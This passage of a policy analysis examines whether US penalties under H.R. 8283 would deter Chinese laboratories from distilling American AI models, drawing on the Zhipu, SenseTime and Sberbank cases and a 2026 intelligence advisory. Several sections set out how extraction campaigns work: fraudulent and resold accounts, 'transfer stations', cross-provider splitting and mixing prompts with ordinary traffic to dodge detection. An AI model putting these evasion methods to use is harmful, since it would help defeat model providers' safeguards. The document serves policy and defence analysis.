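The threat of a penalty can influence a laboratory only if its managers believe that copying would bring the penalty and that stopping would avert it. The DeepSeek case gives them little reason to believe either. The committee approved DeepSeek's listing without announcing it, so the decision could not have put much pressure on the company. Commerce then held back the listing for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek's conduct. Moonshot's managers could reasonably conclude that their company's risk of being penalized depends more on the state of trade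 talks than on whether they stop copying.

Discretion may still have given Washington some leverage over Beijing. Rare-earth shortages could have stopped production at American car and weapons factories, and the administration avoided the worst of them partly by holding back its own controls. That was a reasonable exchange if the shortages would have been severe. But this restraint became part of a truce, and threats against individual laboratories are less credible when carrying them out would endanger that truce.

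The critics think the government has given up too much. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole. Buyers set up new companies as old ones are listed, so a list that stays the same gradually stops fewer of them and gives investigators less to enforce. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from violations of the Entity List.

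A mandatory penalty would address some of these problems, because companies would know the consequences in advance and the president could tell Beijing that Congress had left him no choice. But mandatory sanctions usually depend on a finding by the executive branch, which can delay making it. The 2022 act on trade secret theft requires the president to penalise the companies he names, yet the government did not use it until February 2026, more than three years after it became law.

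Congress can make it harder for a president to delay sanctions by naming the target in legislation. A 2017 law required sanctions for significant purchases from Russia's arms industry. Turkey began receiving Russian air-defence missiles in July 2019, but Trump did not impose the sanctions until December 2020, days after Congress passed a defence bill that singled out Turkey's purchase and gave him 30 days to act.

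Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, tried something similar the week before Commerce listed Megaspeed. His bill would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list the company and imposed interim restrictions. These restrictions are the most useful part of the bill, because the company would remain restricted if Commerce delayed its decision. The Nvidia scandal was probably a stronger reason for the listing than the bill, which had only just been introduced.

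H.R. 8283 requires the early steps, up to the committee's vote, but lets the departments and the president decide whether to impose either penalty. If they waited, an accused laboratory could keep buying and renting as before.

### Would the bill have changed the outcome for DeepSeek?

The US government probably would not impose the penalties. The bill would compel the committee to vote, but the committee reportedly voted to list DeepSeek without that requirement. Commerce then withheld the listing at the next stage, which the bill does not regulate.

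The bill might have helped if it had produced an earlier vote. If it had become law on 1 January 2025, the committee would have had until 30 July to vote. Commerce was still publishing additions then, so a listing approved that month could have appeared before the pause began. This would have required a good deal of luck, especially if the bill is read more narrowly, so that the vote covers only attacks after the assessment. The committee's actual vote was also sometime in 2025, and it may have been early enough for Commerce to have published the listing before October.

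The public list of attackers could have made more difference. If Commerce had found that DeepSeek conducted an attack within the past year, it would have had to publish the company's name even if it didn't add the company to the Entity List. Members of Congress could then have asked why a company Commerce had named could still buy American goods. Instead, the committee's approval stayed secret until Reuters' sources disclosed it. The Megaspeed case suggests that public embarrassment can push Commerce to act, though few export control disputes attract as much attention as the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

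Huizenga's committee amendment may have weakened this part of the bill. It moved responsibility for the public list from the State Department, where an official had already accused DeepSeek of helping China's military, to the more cautious Commerce Department. Officials who wanted to protect the truce could interpret the evidence narrowly or take all the time the bill allows.

A deadline for publishing approved listings would have addressed the DeepSeek problem more directly. Commerce might still have missed it, since agencies often miss statutory deadlines, but the committee's decision would have been harder to hide. The president could also have asked the departments to vote against the listing.

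### How many companies would be affected?

The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to impose "very few" penalties, but does not give a number or name any company. It says this mainly to explain why the government would collect little extra money in fines. It expects officials to refuse more export licences and some more people to break the rules as a result, but predicts this would reduce the deficit by less than $500,000 over ten years.

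Running the programme would cost more, about $7 million a year from 2027 to 2031, which accounts for the office's $35 million total. The office also expects American businesses to lose little income from dealings the bill would prohibit. It puts their costs well below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as major.

These figures are consistent with a government that seldom uses the penalties, but also with one that uses them against a handful of large laboratories. A single freeze could be expensive for American companies if it covered Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and whose models Airbnb uses. The office's low figure for business losses makes sense only if it expects smaller targets or does not expect the president to freeze the property of a company as large as Alibaba.

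Congress has continued to ask for penalties. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China includes a section on penalising illicit extraction. That section fills little more than one of about twelve pages of recommendations, while sharing information and strengthening defences fill about five. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, focused on the committees' warning to American companies that adopt Chinese models.

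The committees also wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models. If so, officials may already have enough evidence to propose several listings under the existing rules. While the truce lasts, they are more likely to list intermediaries such as Megaspeed, or to cite chip diversion or military links, than to penalise a leading Chinese laboratory for distillation alone. Full blocking sanctions on one seem even less likely, because they would cost American companies more and give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate. This could change quickly if the truce broke down, and Commerce would have DeepSeek's approved listing ready to publish.

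## Would the penalties reduce copying?

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and US agencies accuse it of copying American models in 2026. The penalties in H.R. 8283 could still reduce copying, mainly by large companies that are not yet under sanctions and believe they can avoid them by stopping. The penalties would have less effect on companies the United States has already penalised for something else, or on small firms that sell accounts.

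### Zhipu after its listing

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025 for advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Zhipu strongly objected to the listing (Report.az, *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion*).

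Adding Zhipu to the Entity List did not cut off its funding. Within months, investment companies owned by several Chinese city governments put money into it. In January 2026 it raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) by selling shares in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. In June it proposed a second share sale in Shanghai (Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026)). Its bank loans more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 2.2 billion yuan.

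Zhipu's revenue grew from 312 million yuan in 2024 to 724 million in 2025, with the 2025 figure from China Daily (2026). In the first half of 2026 alone, the company, which now uses the English name Z.AI, had revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It still lost 2.1 billion yuan in those six months. The loss is weak evidence that the listing hurt Zhipu, because the company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development, as fast-growing AI companies often do.

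Computing power has been a bigger problem. Demand for Zhipu's models has exceeded its supply of computing since February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Zhipu has responded by raising prices and using Chinese chips. Z.AI reported that its engineers had found ways around these chips' limited memory, that it was running its models on more than 100,000 of them, and that it had cut the cost of each token by 80 percent since the start of the year. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and Zhipu's next flagship model reportedly still depended on rented chips abroad.

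Zhipu released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. If the listing was meant to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces, it had not done so by late 2026.

### SenseTime and Sberbank

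Commerce put SenseTime, the facial recognition company, on the Entity List in October 2019. It accused SenseTime and 27 other organisations of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including through high-technology surveillance. SenseTime denied this and later told investors that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing subsidiary, so the rest of the group could keep buying American goods. By the end of 2023 it reported having about 45,000 AI chips in operation.

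The Treasury banned American investment in SenseTime in December 2021, just before the company was due to sell shares to the public. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million by the end of the month, much of it from Chinese funds that had committed in advance. The ban therefore had more effect on who invested in SenseTime than on how much it raised.

SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.4 billion in 2023 as Chinese cities spent less on surveillance systems. Revenue has since recovered, reaching 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 23 percent on a year earlier, and the company made a profit of 617 million yuan after a loss of 1.5 billion (SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026)). Gross profit rose by only about 300 million yuan, so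 most of the improvement in profit came from other sources, such as lower costs or gains on investments. SenseTime has kept releasing language models, although they have attracted less attention than Zhipu's.

The United States imposed harsher penalties on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It restricted nearly all exports of advanced technology to the country, and in April it also imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that is one of Russia's main AI developers. Sberbank's profit fell by more than three-quarters that year but reached a record in 2023, because most of its business is inside Russia.

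Sberbank released GigaChat, its rival to ChatGPT, in April 2023 and published a version with about 700 billion parameters in November 2025. It had built two supercomputers with Nvidia chips before the war. German Gref, its chief executive, acknowledged in 2023 that graphics processors, the type of chip used to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace. Sberbank evidently kept developing AI after losing American technology, though the loss made the work harder.

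H.R. 8283 would add almost nothing to existing US sanctions on Sberbank. The president has already frozen its property, and an Entity List entry would mostly repeat controls on Russia as a whole. A small Russian developer that is not yet blocked could still lose its American customers and payments. But the US agencies that accused Chinese companies of copying in September 2026 did not name a Russian company, so the bill's penalties are unlikely to matter much in Russia.

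| | Zhipu | SenseTime | Sberbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Entity List, January 2025 | Entity List, October 2019; Treasury investment ban, December 2021 | Blocking sanctions, April 2022, alongside broad export controls on Russia |
| Stated grounds | Helping to modernise China's armed forces | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | Russia's war in Ukraine |
| Funding afterwards | City governments, bank loans and a Hong Kong share sale | A Hong Kong share sale that excluded Americans | Mainly its banking business in Russia |
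| Later results | Revenue up fivefold in the first half of 2026, with heavy losses | Revenue fell after 2021, then recovered; profitable in the first half of 2026 | Profit fell sharply in 2022, then reached a record in 2023 |
| AI models | Leading open-weight models | Regular releases with less influence | GigaChat, used mainly in Russia |

### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of a penalty

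Nobody knows how Zhipu would have done without the listing. Demand for AI that writes software grew enormously in the same period, and Zhipu might have grown even faster with American suppliers. Comparing Zhipu with its unlisted Chinese rivals does not show what a company with free access to chips would have achieved, because the general chip controls have restricted those rivals too.

MiniMax is probably the best comparison. It sold shares in Hong Kong in the same week as Zhipu, raising about HK$4.8 billion. Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax was not on the Entity List, yet it raised only about 10 percent more. This suggests that investors did not see being on the Entity List as a serious threat, but two companies with different products and customers are too few to measure its effect.

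The evidence also has a selection problem, because governments tend to penalise companies that are already important, and these are more likely to find other suppliers and attract state support. A small laboratory might not survive the penalties that Zhipu survived.

The United States did not penalise any of the three companies for copying a model. Their records show how well a company can cope after losing American technology. The bill's supporters are counting on companies that still have that technology to stop copying in order to keep it, and the records don't show whether they would.

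### The September 2026 advisory

The strongest evidence that the threat has not worked so far is the advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also listed the models and abilities each company had targeted, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

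By the middle of 2026, Zhipu had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and used them to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). That was well over a year after it was added to the Entity List. If the accusation is right, the listing did not prevent or discourage Zhipu from copying.

However, Zhipu had little reason to think that ending the copying would get it off the list, because Commerce had listed it for helping China's armed forces. The listing may even have removed a reason not to copy, since Commerce could no longer threaten to add Zhipu to the list. A threat to freeze its property would still give Zhipu some reason to stop, because it sells its services to developers abroad.

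The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", CyberScoop reported. This claim goes much further than saying the companies broke the rules, and there is little public evidence for it. The agencies also tied DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, but DeepSeek released the original versions of both by January 2025, before several of the American models on the agencies' list existed. Those later models could have helped only with updates to V3 and R1 or with newer DeepSeek models.

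The agencies added that the copying probably took place with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld points out that they presented this as an inference and offered no direct evidence that the state had directed the copying. State direction matters for deterrence because a company acting on its own might weigh the loss of American suppliers, while one carrying out a state order might have no choice.

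### Does copying cost almost nothing?

Supporters of the penalties argue that the laboratories copy models because they face few consequences. Khawam wrote in Just Security that the laboratories face a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", and that better technical defences by AI companies cannot change this. When Anthropic closes a fraudulent account, another replaces it within hours. IAPS argues that the companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because the likely consequences were trivial.

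Events in the spring of 2026 fit this argument. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic dates Alibaba's alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June. By those dates, the campaign began on the day the House committee approved Huizenga's bill and continued for six weeks after the White House promised in a memorandum to hold offenders to account. Warnings alone evidently did not stop it, but this does not show that a penalty would fail, because the government had not imposed one on anybody for copying.

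A penalty deters copying only if copying makes the penalty more likely. As a simple formula:

extra expected cost of copying = (chance of a penalty if it copies − chance if it stops) × cost of the penalty

Suppose a laboratory's managers expect losing American suppliers to cost $500 million. If they put the chance of a penalty at 40 percent if they copy and 10 percent if they stop, copying adds 30 percent of $500 million, or $150 million, to their expected costs. If they think the chance is 10 percent either way, copying adds nothing, however severe the penalty.

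The government could deter more copying by making its response predictable than by making it harsher. At present, a company that copies a model is unlikely to be put on the Entity List because the government is reluctant to list companies during the trade truce, and companies can be listed for military links or chip smuggling even if they don't copy. The bill would help only if it increased how much copying raises a company's chance of being listed.

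Whether penalties would deter copying also depends on how much a company gains from it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) considers the gain large. Its June report, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1.

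CNAS overstates the shares when it infers that each company's would exceed the R1 dataset "by orders of magnitude". Divided equally among the three companies, Lambert's estimate gives each 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset. But the shares were very unequal. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek would have collected 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than the R1 dataset, though it may have taken much more from other American models.

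Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek nevertheless makes some of China's most powerful models, and doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions but expects that ending the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trying problems and being rewarded for success.

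To measure the benefit of copying properly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, and CNAS estimates that such training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS bases its own case partly on the argument that competitive companies would hardly run such elaborate campaigns if they gained nothing. That is reasonable, but the accounts are so cheap that even a modest benefit could explain the campaigns. A modest benefit would also make the campaigns easier to deter, though deterring them would then do less for America's lead.

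### Accounts and chips

Critics of the penalties argue that they restrict the wrong thing. A laboratory copies Claude by getting accounts, and the Entity List mainly restricts chips and other goods. CNAS notes that a listing might not even prohibit American companies from serving the laboratory, because Commerce has not traditionally treated hosted services as exports. Blocking sanctions would prohibit it, but Anthropic already refuses to serve customers in China, and the laboratories get accounts by pretending to be someone else.

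One answer is that copying also takes chips. IAPS cites Anthropic's finding that distillation at scale still requires substantial computing power. That requirement applies more to developing a whole model than to training on the copied answers. Even with 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range, 700 H200s could train a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time in a little over three days. A cluster of that size falls below the November rule's threshold for rented chips.

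Some newer copying methods need more computing power than training on a model's finished answers. A laboratory can use an American model to grade its own model's attempts at difficult tasks, then use the grades to guide reinforcement learning. The laboratory's model has to attempt each task many times, which can take a great deal of computing power. Chip controls would therefore limit this kind of copying more effectively.

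A penalty can deter an offence without restricting the means of committing it. A fine can deter a company from dumping waste, for example, even though the company keeps its lorries. To protect its New York shares and its American business, Alibaba might stop using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, even though it needs neither for the copying. By the same reasoning, the penalties would do much less to deter a company with few American suppliers, customers or investors.

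### The spread through published models

Copied abilities can spread beyond the company that copied them. If Moonshot improves a model with Claude's answers and publishes the weights, any other developer can build on the model or train on its answers without an Anthropic account. CNAS expects other Chinese developers to do this. The bill would not cover their use of Moonshot's model, because that model is neither closed nor American.

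Companies in other countries can also build on published models. T-Bank, a Russian bank that the United States placed under blocking sanctions in 2023, built its T-Pro language models on Alibaba's Qwen. If Qwen contains abilities copied from Claude, as the American agencies allege, T-Bank may have benefited from the copying without doing anything that the bill prohibits. Penalising Alibaba now would not remove the weights from T-Bank's computers.

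Penalties could still reduce the supply of new abilities. American models improve every few months, so last year's copied answers lose much of their value. MiniMax seems to have understood this. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's copying campaigns, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the handful of laboratories that copy on a large scale stopped, everyone who builds on their models would gradually fall further behind. The first copier's work helps many others, which is also a reason to act against it.

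This reply is persuasive only if nearly all the main copiers stop. A single laboratory with little left to lose could keep copying and publish models for the rest to use. Zhipu nearly fits that description, since it is already on the Entity List, allegedly copies, and publishes its weights. Laboratories that stopped copying to avoid a penalty could then train on Zhipu's models, so they would lose much less by stopping. Penalties might therefore reduce the number of copiers more than they reduce the use of American models' abilities.

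### Chinese subsidies

Charles Sun, who studies relations between the Chinese state and business, objects more broadly in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026). He argues that China rewards companies for building capable AI however they do it, and that American restrictions strengthen those rewards. A company that loses access to foreign chips depends more on subsidised Chinese ones, which gives it more reason to pursue the government's goals. Copying American models is a quick way to meet those goals. More copying then leads to tighter American controls, and the cycle repeats.

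Some subsidies favour Chinese hardware. A development zone in Beijing repays companies 40 percent of their computing costs if they use Chinese AI chips and 30 percent if they use others. On a bill of 10 million yuan, choosing Chinese chips is worth an extra million yuan. Hangzhou repays 30 percent for Chinese chips and 20 percent for others. Zhipu's move to Chinese chips fits Sun's account, though a shortage of foreign chips would have pushed it to switch even without a subsidy.

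But these payments are small for a leading laboratory. The Beijing zone's basic scheme pays a company at most 20 million yuan, less than 1 percent of what Zhipu spent on research and development in six months. A subsidy of that size would not make up for the loss of foreign customers or large rented clusters. Loans and investment from state institutions are worth much more, and Beijing could increase them for a company under American sanctions.

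Sun's argument also allows for deterrence. If China rewards capable models regardless of how companies build them, a company can earn the reward by hiring more engineers or buying more data. Making copying riskier would push companies towards these alternatives. Sun accepts that enforcement can deter particular illegal acts, such as running fraudulent accounts, and expects demand for AI capability to shift to other sources. A law against model copying would then have achieved its purpose, even though it would not have held back Chinese AI.

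### Would it be better to penalise the account suppliers?

Chinese laboratories often get access to American AI services through "transfer stations", which resell them to people the providers bar. A customer sends a prompt to the station, which passes it to Claude or ChatGPT through one of its own accounts. CNAS found that many of the servers were in Hong Kong and Singapore and many of the shops were on Chinese sites such as Taobao. The leading seller of Claude access on Taobao had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One station, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses.

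CNAS wants the government to start with these intermediaries. It recommends that Commerce add them to the Entity List and that the president freeze the property of those involved in documented campaigns. At the same time, the president would bar American companies from providing AI services to the laboratories. As in Khawam's plan, he would freeze the laboratories' own property only if they continued copying. One successful action against an intermediary could disrupt several laboratories.

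A freeze would suit this purpose better than a listing, because an account seller buys few American goods that need a licence. It does need payment services and servers, some of which American companies provide. Banks and payment companies would look for a blocked seller's name, but the business could quickly reopen as a new company with a new name. CNAS therefore suggests that AI companies also check for servers, staff and payment methods they have seen before.

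Uren is more pessimistic, because the stations have many other customers. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China use them too, often paying 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The stations keep prices low by collecting free trial credits, sharing one subscription among several customers, and sometimes secretly substituting a cheaper model. A laboratory might pay a station $1 million to $3 million for Claude usage that would cost $10 million at official prices. If enforcement doubled the station's price, the laboratory would still pay only $2 million to $6 million.

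Some stations also record their customers' prompts and the models' replies, and sell the records to AI developers. A laboratory could then train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt. The bill's definition of an extraction attack is based on querying, so the laboratory could argue that it had not carried one out. Penalising the station would be easier, since it knowingly supplied the accounts. If it had collected the answers to sell them as training data, it might also count as an attacker.

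Penalising suppliers would mainly make copying slower and more expensive, because there are many of them and they are easy to replace. Large laboratories are better targets for deterrence, as Uren also thinks, because they are few and some have a great deal to lose. The government would probably need to penalise both, because a laboratory that can easily buy accounts will still be tempted to copy. The bill is weaker on suppliers, particularly independent ones in Singapore, which the president probably could not block under section 5(b).

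### How hard is it to tell copying from ordinary use?

Neither approach works unless investigators can identify copying and trace it to a company. CNAS groups the clues into four kinds: the content of the prompts, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the account is used over time. A station can disguise the last three by using bought identities, routing traffic through several countries, and mixing a laboratory's prompts with requests for translations and homework help, but it can't disguise the prompts because the model has to process them.

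The company that made the model may not even see the prompts. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their prompts or Claude's replies with Anthropic. A laboratory that spreads its work across Anthropic, Amazon and a reseller leaves each with only part of the evidence. CNAS proposes that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so they can spot matches without revealing what customers wrote.

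Copying is also rare compared with legitimate heavy use, so even an accurate test would produce many false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical company had 100,000 busy accounts, 500 of which belonged to copiers. A test that caught 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other accounts would flag 450 copiers and 995 innocent customers, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Investigators would do better to look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send related prompts, which is how Anthropic built its case in February.

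The three agencies recommended that AI companies quietly give suspected copiers worse answers, for example with less detailed reasoning. A copier who was told could switch to another account. But as SecureWorld notes, a legitimate heavy user could look much the same and would not know why its results had got worse. The same mistake would be much more serious if it led the government to freeze the user's assets.

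The copy itself may also contain evidence. Bessent said in July that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk. Such traces can show that a developer trained on an American model's answers, but they may not show how it got them. A developer could pick them up from the large amount of ChatGPT and Claude text on the internet, or from another company's published model. To penalise a particular laboratory fairly, the government would also need account records.

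### The charge of hypocrisy

American AI companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. Sokhansanj recounts that Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his own company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's.

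Khawam replies that the Chinese campaigns involved large-scale fraud and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case over pirated books. He also argues that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI from China's armed forces, whatever American companies have done. This is a fair defence of penalties for a military threat, but a less convincing one for a bill that could penalise a developer in Paris for breaking an American company's terms while leaving a developer in California who did the same to the civil courts.

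The United States needs help from foreign governments to act against account sellers in places such as Singapore. The objection does not make fraud harmless, but it could make those governments less willing to help. Fedasiuk would have the United States sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. Foreign police might also find that easier to support, since selling accounts under false identities is probably already a crime in many countries, while training a model on another model's answers usually is not.
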